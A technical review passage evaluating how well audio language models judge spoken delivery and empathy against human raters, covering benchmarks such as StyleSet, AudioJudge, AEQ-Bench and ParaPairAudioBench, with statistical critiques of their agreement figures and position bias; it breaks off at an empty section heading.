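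A model can also look better than it is when many of the human ratings are uncertain. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) examined a text task in which five people labelled whether one sentence followed from another. Across the dataset, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority label, which suggests that the model was as good as a person. But the model disagreed with them on 11% of the items that all five people labelled the same way. The paper recommends reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. For StyleSet, that would mean checking whether Gemini gives low scores to the dialogues that all four raters thought were badly delivered.

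### Words, systems and listeners behind the correlations

Some of the agreement in StyleSet may come from the words spoken rather than their delivery. In the style-instruction task, a clip with the wrong words scores 1 however it sounds, so a judge could identify such clips from a transcript. Qwen-2.5-Omni and Step-Audio sometimes read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing, which could count as adding a word. Some clips must have scored 1, because Qwen's human scores average 2.15 with a standard deviation of 1.31, and scores between 2 and 5 could not vary that much around such a low average. The role-play rubric has a similar problem, since its two lowest scores depend on failed role-playing or poor wording. Chiang and colleagues could have removed this influence by recalculating the correlations using only clips with acceptable words.

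The correlations also reflect differences between the four models, not just differences between clips by the same model. Suppose a judge gave all of a model's clips the same score, equal to that model's average human score. The published averages and standard deviations imply that, on the style instructions, this judge's scores would correlate with those of individual raters at up to about 0.40. GPT-4o-audio reached only 0.355. Gemini reached 0.640, so it must have detected differences between clips by the same model, whether in their words or their delivery.

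Different listeners might have produced different correlations, as with the experts and crowd workers in the Northwestern study. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a text judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so they were not answering at random. StyleSet had only one group of four listeners per task, so it cannot show whether Gemini would agree equally well with other groups, such as actors or voice directors.

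Trained listeners might be especially useful for the role-plays, where the differences can be subtle. *Speech-DRAME* (2025) trained a judge on human ratings of spoken role-play. The judge outperformed all the general-purpose speech judges in the comparison, but it could not reliably distinguish better from worse acting in recordings of real people. Telling a human recording from Step-Audio's output, as Gemini did in StyleSet, is much easier.

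Newer models have since replaced both StyleSet judges. According to the tracking page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google will shut down that model on December 1, 2026, and its replacement is Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o-audio on January 20, 2027, and recommends gpt-audio-1.5 instead. The StyleSet correlations do not apply to the replacements, which may well be better judges, so a developer who switches would have to compare the new judge with human raters again.

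## Ranking systems and judging single clips: AudioJudge

The StyleSet correlations mixed a judge's ability to tell good voice systems from bad ones with its ability to tell good clips from bad ones. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately. Its best judge ranked 13 voice systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. But GPT-4o-audio correctly identified which of two clips was spoken faster only 46.9% of the time, which is about chance level.

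### Narrow questions and whole systems

The clip-level tests consist of six tasks with about 200 pairs each. In the pronunciation task, the judge compares a dictionary recording of a word with a synthetic version and decides whether the pronunciations match. In the speaking-rate task, it picks the faster of two sentences from one speaker. The other tasks cover speaker identity, the naturalness of synthetic English, the quality of noisy Mandarin and the pronunciation of synthetic Thai.

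With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-audio scored 46.0% on pronunciation, while two human annotators scored 69.5%. The annotators scored 77.8% on speaking rate. The model nearly matched them on the naturalness of synthetic English, scoring 70.5% to their 71.0%, but this task included only pairs whose average human ratings differed by more than a point.

For the system-level test, Manakul and colleagues built SpeakBench, a set of 82 spoken instructions, most of which require a particular delivery, such as telling a bedtime story about a robot in a whisper. Four annotators made 508 comparisons between the 13 systems' replies. The correlation of 0.91 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with three specialised prompts, so it differs from the 46.9% result in both judge and task.

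ChatbotArena-Spoken, a set of written chatbot conversations that the researchers converted into synthetic speech, offers a cleaner comparison. Across 7,800 pairs of replies, GPT-4o-audio matched the human verdict (first, second or tie) 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Yet its ranking of the chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 with the human ranking. People voted on the written content, so this result is not evidence of how well the model judges delivery. It does show, on a single dataset, that a model can rank systems almost as people do even when it disagrees with them on many individual pairs.

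### How averaging produces a good ranking

Suppose people prefer system A's reply to system B's on every prompt, and a judge agrees with them on 55% of pairs, with random errors. The judge has a 55% chance of choosing A on a single pair, about an 84% chance of choosing A on most of 101 pairs, and a 99.9% chance of choosing A on most of 1,001 pairs.

Real systems are usually closer than that. If people prefer A on a share w of the prompts, and the judge matches the human choice with probability a, the judge should choose A on a share

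0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

For a judge that is right 55% of the time, 2a − 1 is 0.1, so A's measured lead is only a tenth of its real lead. The table shows how many pairs this judge would need for a 95% chance of ranking A first.

| People prefer A on | Judge should choose A on | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts | 55% | about 270 |
| 90% | 54% | about 420 |
| 60% | 51% | about 6,800 |
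| 52% | 50.2% | about 169,000 |

A noisy judge therefore produces win rates that are too close to 50%, even when it ranks the systems correctly. The judge in *REAL* (2026), for example, ranked four speech synthesisers correctly, but its win rates were off by up to 14.6 percentage points.

Averaging does not remove errors that all favour the same system. Suppose the judge also favours the timbre of B's voice, which lowers A's share by three points. If people prefer A on 90% of prompts, A's share falls from 54% to 51%, and the judge still ranks A first. If people prefer A on 60%, A's share falls from 51% to 48%, and the judge wrongly ranks B first. Adding more clips would then make the wrong ranking look more certain.

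In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) observed both outcomes with text judges. Five models re-judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies that users had voted on, and all five agreed poorly with the votes on single pairs (median kappa 0.22). Two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, still reliably identified the users' preferred system in 22 of 23 comparisons after only 25 verdicts each. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so in 16 of the 23 with up to 100 verdicts. Han and Kim conclude that bias, not noise, limits how much extra verdicts from such a judge can help.

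### Closely matched systems on SpeakBench

SpeakBench includes some very unequal systems. People gave GPT-4o-audio a win rate of 80% and Moshi, an open-source model, 12%. Five similar systems, which each connect a strong text model to a speech synthesiser, have human win rates from 56% to 67%. Among these five, the judge's order has a Spearman correlation of −0.30 with the human order, calculated from the published win rates. This hardly affects the correlation across all 13 systems. A judge that reversed the five and placed the other eight perfectly would still reach 0.89.

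The human ranking of these systems is also uncertain, so the judge may not be at fault here. Each system took part in about 78 of the 508 comparisons, so a win rate near 57% has a standard error of five to six percentage points. A developer choosing among the five would need many more human comparisons before testing whether a judge could replace human raters.

The ranking also doesn't show that the judge detected the requested whispers. The SpeakBench prompt instructs the judge to consider both words and delivery, and Manakul and colleagues note that the weakest systems had trouble even understanding the instructions. A judge could rank those systems near the bottom from their words alone.

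### A perfect ranking of five systems

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly high correlations on a test of paralinguistic control. Its 1,001 queries, each in Chinese and English, ask for features such as a sarcastic tone, a sigh or a gradual change from a whisper to normal volume. Gemini 3 Pro compares each system's reply with a fixed baseline system's reply, with the two presented in random order. It has to cite moments in the audio and rate content, fluency and paralinguistic features before it names a winner.

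Human judges compared 416 of the pairs. The Spearman correlation between the rankings based on their choices and those based on the model's was 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. But each language had only five systems, so swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, the next possible value. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 correlate with the human ranking at 0.90 or higher, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time.

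The result is therefore probably not luck, but the test was much easier than its 416 pairs make it sound, because most of the systems were far apart, with English scores of 65, 49, 31, 16 and 14 out of 100. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the people chose the same winner on a single pair. A developer would need to know that before using the judge to screen individual replies.

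### Changing the prompt

Manakul and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-audio's clip-level accuracy by adding a transcript, giving it example pairs with the correct answers, and joining separate clips into one recording with an audible signal between them. They joined the clips on the reasoning that a model may compare sounds better within one stream than when text interrupts the audio.

| Prompt design | Pronunciation | Speaking rate | Speaker identity | Average of six tasks |
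|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 46.0% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Automatic transcript added | 46.5% | 41.9% | 53.5% | 58.5% |
| Correct transcript added | 63.0% | 39.1% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Four examples, all clips separate | 46.5% | 53.6% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Test clips joined, no examples | 66.0% | 54.2% | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| Test clips joined, four joined examples | 66.5% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
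| Two human annotators | 69.5% | 77.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |

Joining the two test clips accounts for most of the improvement. Worked examples did not raise the average when the clips were separate and raised it by only 1.5 points when the clips were joined, although the examples helped more with speaker identity. Using six or eight examples instead of four lowered the average. A correct transcript made the judge much better at assessing pronunciation but worse than chance at assessing speaking rate, perhaps because it relied on a misleading feature of the text.

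Even the design that performed best on average was right only 55.3% of the time on speaking rate. This matters for empathy because pace helps distinguish a patient condolence from a brisk one.

On Thai speech, prompted GPT-4o-audio scored 64.0%, against 53.5% for UTMOS, a specialised predictor of listening scores trained on human ratings. On synthetic English, UTMOS beat the best GPT-4o-audio prompt design (77.5% against 71.0%).

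Whether GPT-4o-audio compared two clips directly or scored them separately affected accuracy more than any of these additions. When it scored each clip from 1 to 5 and the researchers used the two scores to pick a winner, accuracy on the three speech-quality tasks was between 46.5% and 52.8%. When it compared the same clips directly, accuracy was between 65.5% and 70.5%. The separate scores also typically differed from the human averages by about 1.8 points.

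### Separate judges for words, delivery and sound

For SpeakBench, Manakul and colleagues also split the judge into three, each with its own prompt. One prompt covers only the words, another only paralinguistic features, and the third technical speech quality, including clarity and naturalness. Each judge returns a winner or a tie, and the final result is decided by majority vote.

Using joined examples and three judges together worked best for GPT-4o-audio but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single GPT-4o-audio judge had a correlation of 0.731 with the human ranking. This rose to 0.775 with joined examples, 0.802 with three judges and 0.846 with both. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 0.846 and reached 0.857 with joined examples, 0.912 with three judges and 0.857 with both.

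These differences are less certain than three decimal places imply. Misplacing one system by four ranks in an otherwise perfect list of 13 produces a gap as large as the one between 0.857 and 0.912. A rough 95% interval for the 0.912, calculated by the same method as for StyleSet, is 0.73 to 0.97. The researchers also chose the best of several designs on the same data, which tends to inflate the winner's score. A developer should probably treat splitting by aspect as a promising option to test, not an established improvement.

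The majority vote can hide a difference in empathy. The slow and brisk readings of the condolence have identical words, and the recordings might be equally clear and natural. The judges of words and sound quality would then both return a tie and outvote a delivery judge that correctly preferred the slow reading. Someone who cares about delivery would do better to look at that judge's verdict separately.

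### Position bias

Manakul and colleagues checked for position bias by presenting each pair in both orders. On speaking rate, GPT-4o-audio judged whichever clip came second to be faster in both orders in 49.2% of cases, and whichever came first in 1.1%. On the naturalness of synthetic English, the bias was reversed: it preferred the first clip in both orders in 33.5% of cases and the second in 5.0%. On SpeakBench, the two directions were nearly balanced, at 9.8% and 12.5%. No single correction would work for all three. They also found a bias towards longer replies.

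On the naturalness task, position mattered more when the two clips had similar human ratings, so the bias is a particular problem for comparing closely matched systems. Harder comparisons do not affect every model this way. Norman and colleagues tested 16 text judges, and three changed their verdicts with the order at least 2.4 times as often on a harder benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often.

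The position of the correct answer still affects newer speech models' accuracy. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Put It Matters*, tested five of these models on sets of five recordings, moving the correct answer through every position. Accuracy differed by 5.8 to 13.8 percentage points between the best and worst positions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which replaced the Gemini model used with StyleSet, was right on 44% of pitch questions when the correct recording came first and 86% when it came later.

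An average over tasks can hide position bias. When the correct recording came first, both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did worse at finding the longest recording and better at finding the shortest. Wang and colleagues also sent identical prompts twice, and the answer changed from correct to wrong or the reverse in 7% to 16% of cases. Some of the reversals in an order-swap test may therefore be random variation instead of position bias.

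Joining clips may also make position bias worse, depending on the model. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a clean recording and one with noise as strong as the speech. With joined clips, gpt-audio-1.5, which OpenAI recommends as a successor to GPT-4o-audio, chose the same position in both orders 97% of the time. With separate clips this fell to 61%, but the model then chose the clean recording in only 39% of trials. Gemini 3 Flash did better with joined clips, choosing the same position 5% of the time and the clean recording 98% of the time. The advice to join clips came from experiments with GPT-4o-audio and evidently does not apply to gpt-audio-1.5.

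A developer can run every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, which doubles the number of judgements. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a related method, varying the order of multiple-choice answers, reduces audio models' bias in most cases. Randomising the order requires only one judgement per pair and stops position from consistently favouring one system, but position still affects each verdict. Neither method helps if the model can't detect the difference between the clips.

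### Ranking several answers to the same prompt

A judge that ranks systems well may still be a poor reward model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces several replies to one prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The judge therefore has to distinguish between clips that have the same speaker and task and may differ only slightly.

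Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, tested this ability directly. For each of 40 prompts, they sampled about eight replies from VITA-Audio, and they did the same with Kimi-Audio. People rated the words from a transcript and the delivery from the audio, both from 1 to 5. Five speech judges scored the same two qualities. The table gives the Spearman correlation between judge and human scores within each prompt, averaged over the prompts.

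| Judge | VITA-Audio: words | VITA-Audio: delivery | Kimi-Audio: words | Kimi-Audio: delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.699 | 0.294 | 0.700 | 0.505 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.623 | 0.201 | 0.573 | 0.230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.583 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.539 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.383 | 0.098 | 0.455 | 0.195 |

Every judge was better at ranking replies by their words than by their delivery. Pooling replies across prompts would have hidden much of the weakness on delivery. Across all 319 Kimi-Audio replies, GPT-4o-audio's delivery scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.660 with the human scores, but the rank correlation within prompts was 0.195. These are different statistics, but the gap suggests that the judge mostly detected which prompts had led to good or bad delivery, rather than which of the eight replies to a prompt sounded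 best.

Part of the gap between words and delivery may come from the replies themselves. For VITA-Audio, human scores within a prompt had a variance of 1.07 for words and 0.39 for delivery, so there was less difference in delivery to detect. Chen and colleagues also do not report how well human raters agreed with one another, so the highest achievable correlation is unknown. Whatever its cause, a weak signal is a problem for training, because at a correlation near 0.1 the reply the judge rewards most is not much more likely than the others to have the best delivery.

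Chen and colleagues therefore used the judge's scores to adjust only the text part of the model's output, and trained the speech part on example replies. Applying preference training to both parts lowered VITA-Audio's average score on a speaking-style benchmark from 2.55 to 1.22, while restricting the same method to text left the score almost unchanged at 2.56. One possible reason for the drop is that the delivery scores were unreliable. Another is that a preference between two whole replies gives little information about which of their many speech tokens, the small units of sound that the model generates, should change.

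## Empathy in spoken replies: AEQ-Bench

AEQ-Bench covers empathy, while most of the tests described so far covered speaking style or general quality. Luo and colleagues built it to test whether models can reply empathetically to a spoken remark, and whether they can judge the empathy of a spoken reply without a transcript. When rating delivery, the best judge agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other. However, this result used a lenient measure of agreement, and on a finer scale agreement fell to 43%.

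### Changing the context and the tone

The benchmark has 1,885 items. Each one pairs a recorded remark with a short written summary of the conversation before it. The remarks come from the television series *Friends*, from YouTube videos and podcasts, and from a studio collection in which speakers act out emotions.

Each *Friends* remark appears with three different contexts, and each YouTube or podcast remark with two. In an example from Luo and colleagues, someone who says "That café is up a really steep hill" may be hinting at a worry about accessibility. A good reply acknowledges that worry without the speaker having to ask. In the studio recordings, the speaker uses four different tones for each context.

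These variations test the systems that reply, not the judges. The replies differ in both words and delivery, so a judge could give plausible delivery scores by attending to the words instead. Luo and colleagues note that most of the synthetic replies sounded neutral, and that the GPT and Qwen judges relied mainly on the text when naming a reply's emotion.

### Agreement on three qualities

People and model judges rated each reply as Good, Fair or Poor on coherence, supportiveness and delivery. Coherence is whether the reply fits the remark and its context, both logically and emotionally. Supportiveness concerns the words, and delivery concerns the voice. Twelve students rated replies from five systems, two systems at a time, on 180 sampled items. The model judges received the same instructions, plus samples of each level of delivery.

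The table shows how often each judge's ratings were consistent with the human ones. The first row compares two human raters.

| Rater | Coherence | Supportiveness | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 87.6% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 84.9% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.3% | 88.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.9% | 57.3% | 66.3% |

GPT-4o-audio's lead over the second human on delivery is too small to mean much. The published percentages fit 94 consistent results out of 106 for GPT-4o-audio and 154 out of 178 for the human pairs. The 95% interval for GPT-4o-audio's rate of consistent results runs from about 81% to 93%.

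### How much agreement chance would produce

Luo and colleagues compared raters by how they scored two systems' replies to the same item. Two raters count as consistent if they prefer the same system, if both give a tie, or if one gives a tie and the other scores the replies one point apart. For example, if a listener rates one reply Good and the other Fair while the judge rates both Fair, the two count as consistent even though the judge's scores don't reflect the difference the listener heard.

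The paper gives no chance level for this rule, but we can calculate one. Imagine two raters who ignore the audio and pick Good, Fair or Poor with equal probability. Each prefers the first system a third of the time, prefers the second a third of the time and gives a tie a third of the time. Each sees a one-point difference, in either direction, with probability 4/9. The raters are then consistent in three ways:

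- They prefer the same system, with probability 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.
- They both give a tie, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- One gives a tie and the other sees a one-point difference, with probability 2 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 8/27.

The total for random scoring is 17/27, or about 63%. Without the allowance for ties it would be 33%. Qwen2-Audio's 66.3% on delivery is therefore close to chance, and its figures for coherence and supportiveness are lower.

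Real ratings are not spread evenly over the three levels. The human delivery ratings averaged about 1.6 on a scale from 1 (Good) to 3 (Poor), so Good was probably the most common rating. The next table shows the same calculation for two illustrative uneven mixes, and for a rater who gives every reply the same score. This rater always reports a tie, so the two raters count as inconsistent only when the other rater sees a two-point difference.

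| Share of Good, Fair and Poor | Average rating | Two random raters | One random rater, one constant rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.0 | 63% | 78% |
| 55%, 30%, 15% | 1.6 | 69% | 84% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.4 | 74% | 86% |

A judge that rated everything Fair could thus score in the mid-80s without using the audio. These figures are only a rough guide to the published results, because other mixes of scores with the same average would give different numbers. Luo and colleagues also averaged the human scores before comparing them with a judge's, which allows half-point differences that the calculation leaves out.

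The human raters did distinguish between replies. Their intraclass correlation for delivery was 0.86, which they could not have reached by giving every reply the same score. It would be more informative to have the same statistic for the judges, or to know how often each judge chose the reply that humans preferred in pairs where the human preference was clear.

### Disagreement about the best voices

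GPT-4o-audio behaved a little like the constant rater. The table below gives its average delivery ratings, weighting the three sources of remarks equally; lower ratings are better.

| System that replied | Humans | GPT-4o-audio as judge | Qwen3-Omni as judge | Qwen2.5-Omni as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.24 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.29 | 1.85 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
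| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.56 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.31 | 1.44 |

The human averages span 0.75 points, while GPT-4o-audio's span 0.19 and are all close to Fair. GPT-4o-audio therefore probably gave many ties, which the consistency rule treats leniently.

All three judges separated the top three systems from the bottom two, as people did, but they ordered the top three differently. Listeners preferred the delivery of both Qwen systems to GPT-4o-audio's, while all three judges put GPT-4o-audio first. Two of those judges are Qwen models, so a bias toward related models does not by itself explain the disagreement. The gap between listeners and judges was widest on the acted emotional speech, where lower is better and people rated GPT-4o-audio's delivery 1.90 and Qwen3-Omni's 1.28. Qwen3-Omni, as a judge, gave GPT-4o-audio a perfect 1.00.

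This disagreement probably had no effect on GPT-4o-audio's 88.7%. Four of the ten possible pairings of systems include GPT-4o-audio's own replies. Excluding those pairings would reduce the 180 items to 108, close to the 106 comparisons that the percentages imply. If they were excluded, the 88.7% doesn't cover the comparisons on which judges and listeners are known to disagree.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EchoMind*, found a similar split with another judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters scored how well a reply's voice suited the user's vocal style and emotional state, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini gave Step-Audio 3.35, GPT-4o-audio 3.34 and Qwen2.5-Omni 3.27, while the human raters gave them 4.15, 2.49 and 3.73. Zhou and colleagues describe the human and automatic rankings as consistent overall, but that is hard to accept for this quality, because the human raters put GPT-4o-audio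 far behind the other two.

Their raters found GPT-4o-audio's replies too long and formally structured, and its voice more formal than the other systems' softer, warmer voices. Luo and colleagues likewise describe GPT-4o-audio's delivery as fast, smooth and standardised, and Qwen2.5-Omni's as reflective and moderately paced. One possible explanation is that the judges reward polish where listeners want warmth, but neither study tested this by changing one feature at a time. A developer who chose the highest-scoring voice for a support assistant would be choosing one that listeners found less comforting.

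### From three points to five

Luo and colleagues then repeated the delivery test on a five-point scale. A model judging the audio directly still ranked the systems in roughly the same order as humans did, but its consistency with the human ratings was only 43%.

How poor the 43% figure is depends on how agreement was counted. Under the same rule as before, two raters choosing at random, with equal probability, among five levels would be consistent about 49% of the time, so the judge did no better than chance. If 43% is the share of identical scores, the chance level is 20%, and the judge did better than chance. In either case, a finer scale makes chance agreement less likely, so part of the fall from the earlier figures is due to the scale rather than the judge.

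The meaning of the scores changed too. On the three-point scale, Good delivery is warm, calm and patient. On the five-point scale, a 3 is typical machine-like speech, a 4 is slightly more emotional, and a 5 is highly expressive and human-like. A quiet, restrained condolence might be rated Good on the three-point scale but only a 3 or 4 on the five-point scale.

Adding points to a scale does not always reduce agreement between human and model raters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six text models rate the same 150 written items on three scales, with fractions allowed. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. Agreement varied much more by type of task. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences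 mean the same thing, 0.582 for rating the quality of summaries and 0.517 for rating open-ended answers.

Judging fine differences in delivery resembles the subjective tasks, so a coarser scale may only hide the judge's difficulty. If the judge rates two voices Good on a three-point scale, a developer can't tell which is more comforting, no matter how closely the judge's ratings match people's.

Newer speech judges also agree with people more on some tasks than on others. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT Audio 1.5, with human ratings of synthetic speech. Agreement was higher where raters could check a clip against a known answer, such as whether a voice had read a number correctly. On expressive speech, agreement was uneven and depended on how easy the answer was to verify. Ayllon and colleagues,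 who work at the voice company Hume AI, did not test the judges on replies in conversation because human rating methods are less standardised there. We therefore can't tell from their results whether newer judges would agree with the listeners on AEQ-Bench.

### Judging from a description of the sound

A model that has trouble judging delivery from audio might do better with a written description. Luo and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-Omni describe the replies and giving the judge those descriptions as additional context.

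Letting the model describe the voice freely made its scores less accurate. The descriptions tended to be too favorable, with phrases such as "calm, gentle, and empathetic", and the resulting scores were too high. Luo and colleagues then told the model to describe the sound objectively. This brought the scores closer to the human ones, but they were now too low.

Both errors are easy to understand. A description like "calm, gentle, and empathetic" already contains a verdict, so a judge that reads it has little left to decide. An objective description avoids this but can leave out what made the voice comforting. "Medium pitch, steady pace, two short pauses" could describe a considerate reply or an indifferent one, depending on where the pauses fall and how the speaker resumes after them. Luo and colleagues conclude that captions cannot replace listening to the audio.

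In *MTalk-Bench*, model judges were more reliable with transcripts that included notes on vocal and background sounds than with raw audio. On raw audio, their Spearman correlations with human judgments of these non-verbal qualities fell as low as 0.10 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *ParaS2S* (2025) also converts vocal features into text before judging, because audio models tended to infer the tone from the words.

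These findings are compatible because a judge that gets almost nothing from the recording can only gain from a reasonable description, while one that already ranks systems in roughly the right order can be misled by a poor one. Much depends on who or what writes the description. In AEQ-Bench, another general-purpose audio model wrote the descriptions, and they had biases of their own. A developer who wants to use descriptions should first check them against what listeners hear, separately from the final scores.

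### Scoring empathy from the words alone

A cheaper option is to ignore the sound and calculate an empathy score from the words of the reply. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ER-EDF*, did this to evaluate a method that chooses a strategy for each reply, such as calming an angry user or sharing a happy user's joy. They compared three text-based metrics with human preferences:

- The Empathy-Concern Index uses a list in which each word has a weight for empathy and another for distress. It averages the difference over the whole reply, then applies penalties for repetition, excessive length and more empathy than the situation calls for.
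- Emo-BERT measures how similar the emotional words in a reply are to those in a model answer.
- Emp-BERT compares the whole reply with the model answer, using a language model trained to recognise emotion.

Raters listened to the preceding conversation and chose the more empathetic of two replies. In the paper's sample question, the replies appear as text.

| Metric | Matches human choice | Kendall correlation with human choice |
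|---|---|---|
| Emo-BERT | 75.5% | 0.22 |
| Emp-BERT | 75.0% | 0.13 |
| Empathy-Concern Index | 68.5% | 0.04 |

Jin and colleagues take the match rates as confirmation that the metrics are valid. But across the five models they tested, people preferred the reply produced with the new method about 80% of the time. If the metrics were checked on those same comparisons, as seems likely, always picking the new method's reply would have matched people's choices more often than any of the three metrics did.

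The low correlations point to the same problem. Suppose people choose the new method in 80% of pairs and a metric independently chooses it in 90%. The metric would still agree with people in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. Emo-BERT has the best evidence of a real relation with human preferences, but the relation is weak.

The 75% is also not directly comparable to AEQ-Bench's 88.7%, because random guessing would match a forced choice between two replies half the time, while random scores would pass the AEQ-Bench rule at least 63% of the time in the examples above.

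## Choosing between two deliveries or calling a tie: ParaPairAudioBench

The AEQ-Bench rule counted many ties as agreement, so a judge could score well without noticing any difference between two voices. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite fault, naming a winner when there is none. Judges compare two recordings and answer "A", "B" or "tie", and "tie" is the only correct answer for nearly half of the pairs. The best judge usually picked the better recording when there was one, but it recognised fewer than one in five ties on speaking style.

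### How the pairs work

The benchmark has 5,175 pairs of human recordings from public speech collections. Each pair comes with an instruction about one of five qualities: style (such as whispering or sounding confused), speaking rate, emphasis on a word, age or gender. The judge chooses the clip that follows the instruction better. Style and emphasis are the closest to expressiveness.

Suppose the instruction asks for a whisper. A style pair can then take three forms:

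- One speaker whispers and the other sounds happy, so the whisper should win.
- Both speakers whisper, which is a "both good" tie.
- One speaker sounds happy and the other confused, which is a "both bad" tie.

The two speakers may read the same sentence, such as "The shop closes at nine", or different ones. When the task is to detect whispering, the wording should not affect the judge's decision.

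Style has 720 pairs with a clear winner and 720 ties, half of them "both good". Emphasis has 415 pairs with a clear winner and 445 ties, all "both bad", because Jeon and colleagues could not reliably verify that two speakers had stressed a word equally. When the sentences in an emphasis pair differ, both contain the word to be stressed. Speaking rate has no ties, and both deliveries in a pair always use the same sentence.

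### Accuracy on clear winners and ties

Six people judged 50 pairs for each quality. The models judged all the pairs in both orders. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Judge | All five qualities | Style: clear winner | Style: tie | Emphasis: clear winner | Emphasis: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 79.2 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5 | 79.0 | 18.0 | 82.3 | 19.3 |
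| Kimi-Audio-7B | 50.2 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 79.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 46.4 | 69.0 | 3.8 | 74.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 44.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
| SpeechJudge-7B | 33.8 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 63.0 | 4.7 |

SpeechJudge-7B did slightly worse than random guessing, which would average about 37% across the five qualities. Its developers trained it for a different task, judging which clip sounds more natural.

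A judge that always picks a winner at random gets about half of the clear winners right and none of the ties, so Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 54.0% on style is close to guessing. Gemini's 79.0% is well above that and not far below the human 86.0%. But Gemini also picked a winner in most of the style ties, so its choice of a clip is weak evidence that the clip is better.

The human percentages are consistent with 300 individual answers per quality, so they describe a typical listener rather than a panel's majority vote. They are imprecise because people heard only about 25 style ties, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 85.3% and 18.0%.

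The judges may get some "both bad" pairs wrong because the two clips can miss the target by different amounts. If the instruction asks for a whisper, a calm voice is arguably closer than a shout. Jeon and colleagues do not report "both good" and "both bad" ties separately, so it is unclear how much this contributed. Still, most human answers on these pairs were correct, and a developer needs to know when neither voice follows the instruction.

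### Forced choices on a leaderboard

Failing to call ties matters most when two systems are similar, because most of their replies will be about equally good. Suppose two voice systems answer 1,000 prompts. Listeners prefer system A on 120, prefer system B on 80 and hear no difference on the other 800. A judge with Gemini's accuracy on style would name a winner in about 656 of those 800 ties. At least three-quarters of the winners it named would therefore come from pairs where listeners heard no difference.

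If the judge split those 656 verdicts evenly between A and B, they would only add noise. A judge that was right about every clear winner but never called a tie would need about five times as many pairs as a perfect judge to measure A's lead with the same certainty. A consistent bias is worse because averaging does not remove it. If 55% of the 656 verdicts went to B, the ties alone would give B 66 more wins than A, which is more than A's real lead of 40.

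Presentation order can also decide ties. Park and colleagues gave six judges two copies of the same recording and made them choose one. When the copies were joined into a single stream, gpt-audio-1.5 chose the first copy 10% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 35% of the time, and two open models every time. A leaderboard that always played one system first would give that system a large advantage or disadvantage, depending on the judge.

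Position bias also affected pairs with a clear winner. Jeon and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy when the right clip always came first with its accuracy when the right clip always came second. SpeechJudge-7B's accuracy was 29.4 points higher when the right clip came second. This figure includes ties, which the model almost never recognised in either order, so the gap on clear winners alone was probably 50 to 60 points. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B instead favoured the first clip.

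### Same words and different words

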